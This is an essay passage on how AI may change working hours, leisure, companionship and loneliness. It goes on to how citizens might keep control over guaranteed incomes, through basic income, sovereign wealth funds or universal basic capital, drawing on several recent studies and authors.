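Stevenson expects AI to intensify office work in the same way, with more reports, shorter deadlines and higher standards. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports that this happened during an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. This was only one company, and enthusiasm for a new tool may wear off.

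*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a much larger Danish study, found hardly any change. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, but neither their recorded hours nor their earnings changed measurably. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than today's AI agents, so it can't rule out larger effects now.

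Even if AI saves a lot of working time, that time won't necessarily go to workers. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work at a firm with 100 employees. The firm could give everyone a four-day week at full pay, lay off 20 people, or keep everyone on full hours and produce a quarter more. The four-day-week trials suggest that the first option would improve sleep and reduce stress, but competition may push firms towards the other two. OpenAI has proposed more pilots of the four-day week, but these would help only if employers kept the shorter hours afterwards.

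Stevenson notes that much of the twentieth century's decline in work came in childhood and old age. Teenagers stayed in school and older people retired, which they could do partly because incomes had risen widely. AI could also lead to longer education and earlier retirement while people in their forties stay as busy as ever. Stevenson stresses that shared evenings and weekends matter as well as total hours.

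### Chatbots and company

Some people may spend their free time talking to AI. In a 2025 trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke to it and whether they discussed personal matters, but people chose how much to use it. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but lonely people may have had more reason to use it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

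Other experiments have found short-term benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos did. The relief recurred each day of a week-long study.

A longer and larger experiment was less encouraging. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with them. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them. A month of use brought no detectable improvement in mental or social health. Chatbots can probably relieve loneliness for a short time, but there is no good evidence yet that they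 can replace friends.

Collier thinks that human relationships will structure people's lives once they no longer work, and she is "afraid" of this. She worries that people who get their dignity from belonging to a group spend a lot of effort defending their place in it. She gives three main examples. Courtiers at Versailles had every material comfort and spent their days on gossip and precedence. Wealthy women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s sat on charity boards, though about a third of them disliked the work and several doubted that it achieved anything. Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s had warm, close friendships but bullied boys who did too well at school.

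These cases challenge the baseline view, because its three goods may not go together. The West Enders had plenty of company, but the group limited their autonomy, and in all three places people cared intensely about their standing. Still, the courtiers depended on royal favour, and the West Enders depended on relatives and neighbours in hard times. A guaranteed income of one's own would make it easier to leave an oppressive group. The Midwestern women are harder to explain by dependence, since they were born to privilege and some still did work they disliked because others expected it. Collier acknowledges that West Enders who wanted a different life had often already moved out, which would make those who stayed look more conformist.

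The West End also shows that friendship doesn't protect people from decisions made elsewhere. Residents repeatedly failed to organise against Boston's plan to demolish the neighbourhood, and the city tore it down. They distrusted anyone who tried to lead and had no unions or civic associations of their own.

### Who controls the guarantee

People who live on a guaranteed income would need a way to defend it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the machines and companies that produce the income.

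- With philanthropy, the owners give money away and can stop when they like.
- With a basic income, citizens vote for a government that taxes the owners.
- With a sovereign wealth fund, the government itself owns shares, so it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad.
- With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly and can vote as a shareholder.
- In the most extreme version, citizens could also switch off some of the machines, much as workers can strike.

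The case for more control is partly historical. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because governments and employers needed workers who could read, organise and strike. If they no longer need workers, they may eventually stop paying them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But most voters expect to be old one day, so they have a reason to support pensions. Voters might do less for people who had never had jobs, unless that group included nearly everyone.

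Elections are also a weaker safeguard if a government can ignore them. Amodei worries that an automated army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he wants autonomous weapons to be answerable to courts and legislatures. He is worried about tyranny in general, but a right to an income also gives people little protection if they can't remove a government that breaks the law.

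Owning shares would protect people against a change of government better than a monthly payment would, but it would also expose them to the stock market. Someone whose whole minimum came from shares in one AI company could lose it if a competitor released a better model. A fund that held shares across the economy would be safer, and tax-funded payments could make up the difference in years when the fund did badly. Taxes and shares guard against different dangers, which is a reason to use both.

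The government could also pay everyone in cash and let them buy shares if they wanted. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why this might not work. People used to earning wages may save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who don't buy shares, from a few very powerful owners. The same problem arises if people can sell the shares they own. A man who sold his to pay off a debt would rely on the state again, so some proposals restrict sales, which gives him more security but less freedom to choose.

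Workers have more power to demand a stake through any of these arrangements now than they would after machines had replaced them, because they can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Altman's offer has a similar advantage over a promise of future payments, because a company can't easily take back shares it has already given away. But the stake under discussion is only 1 to 5 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.
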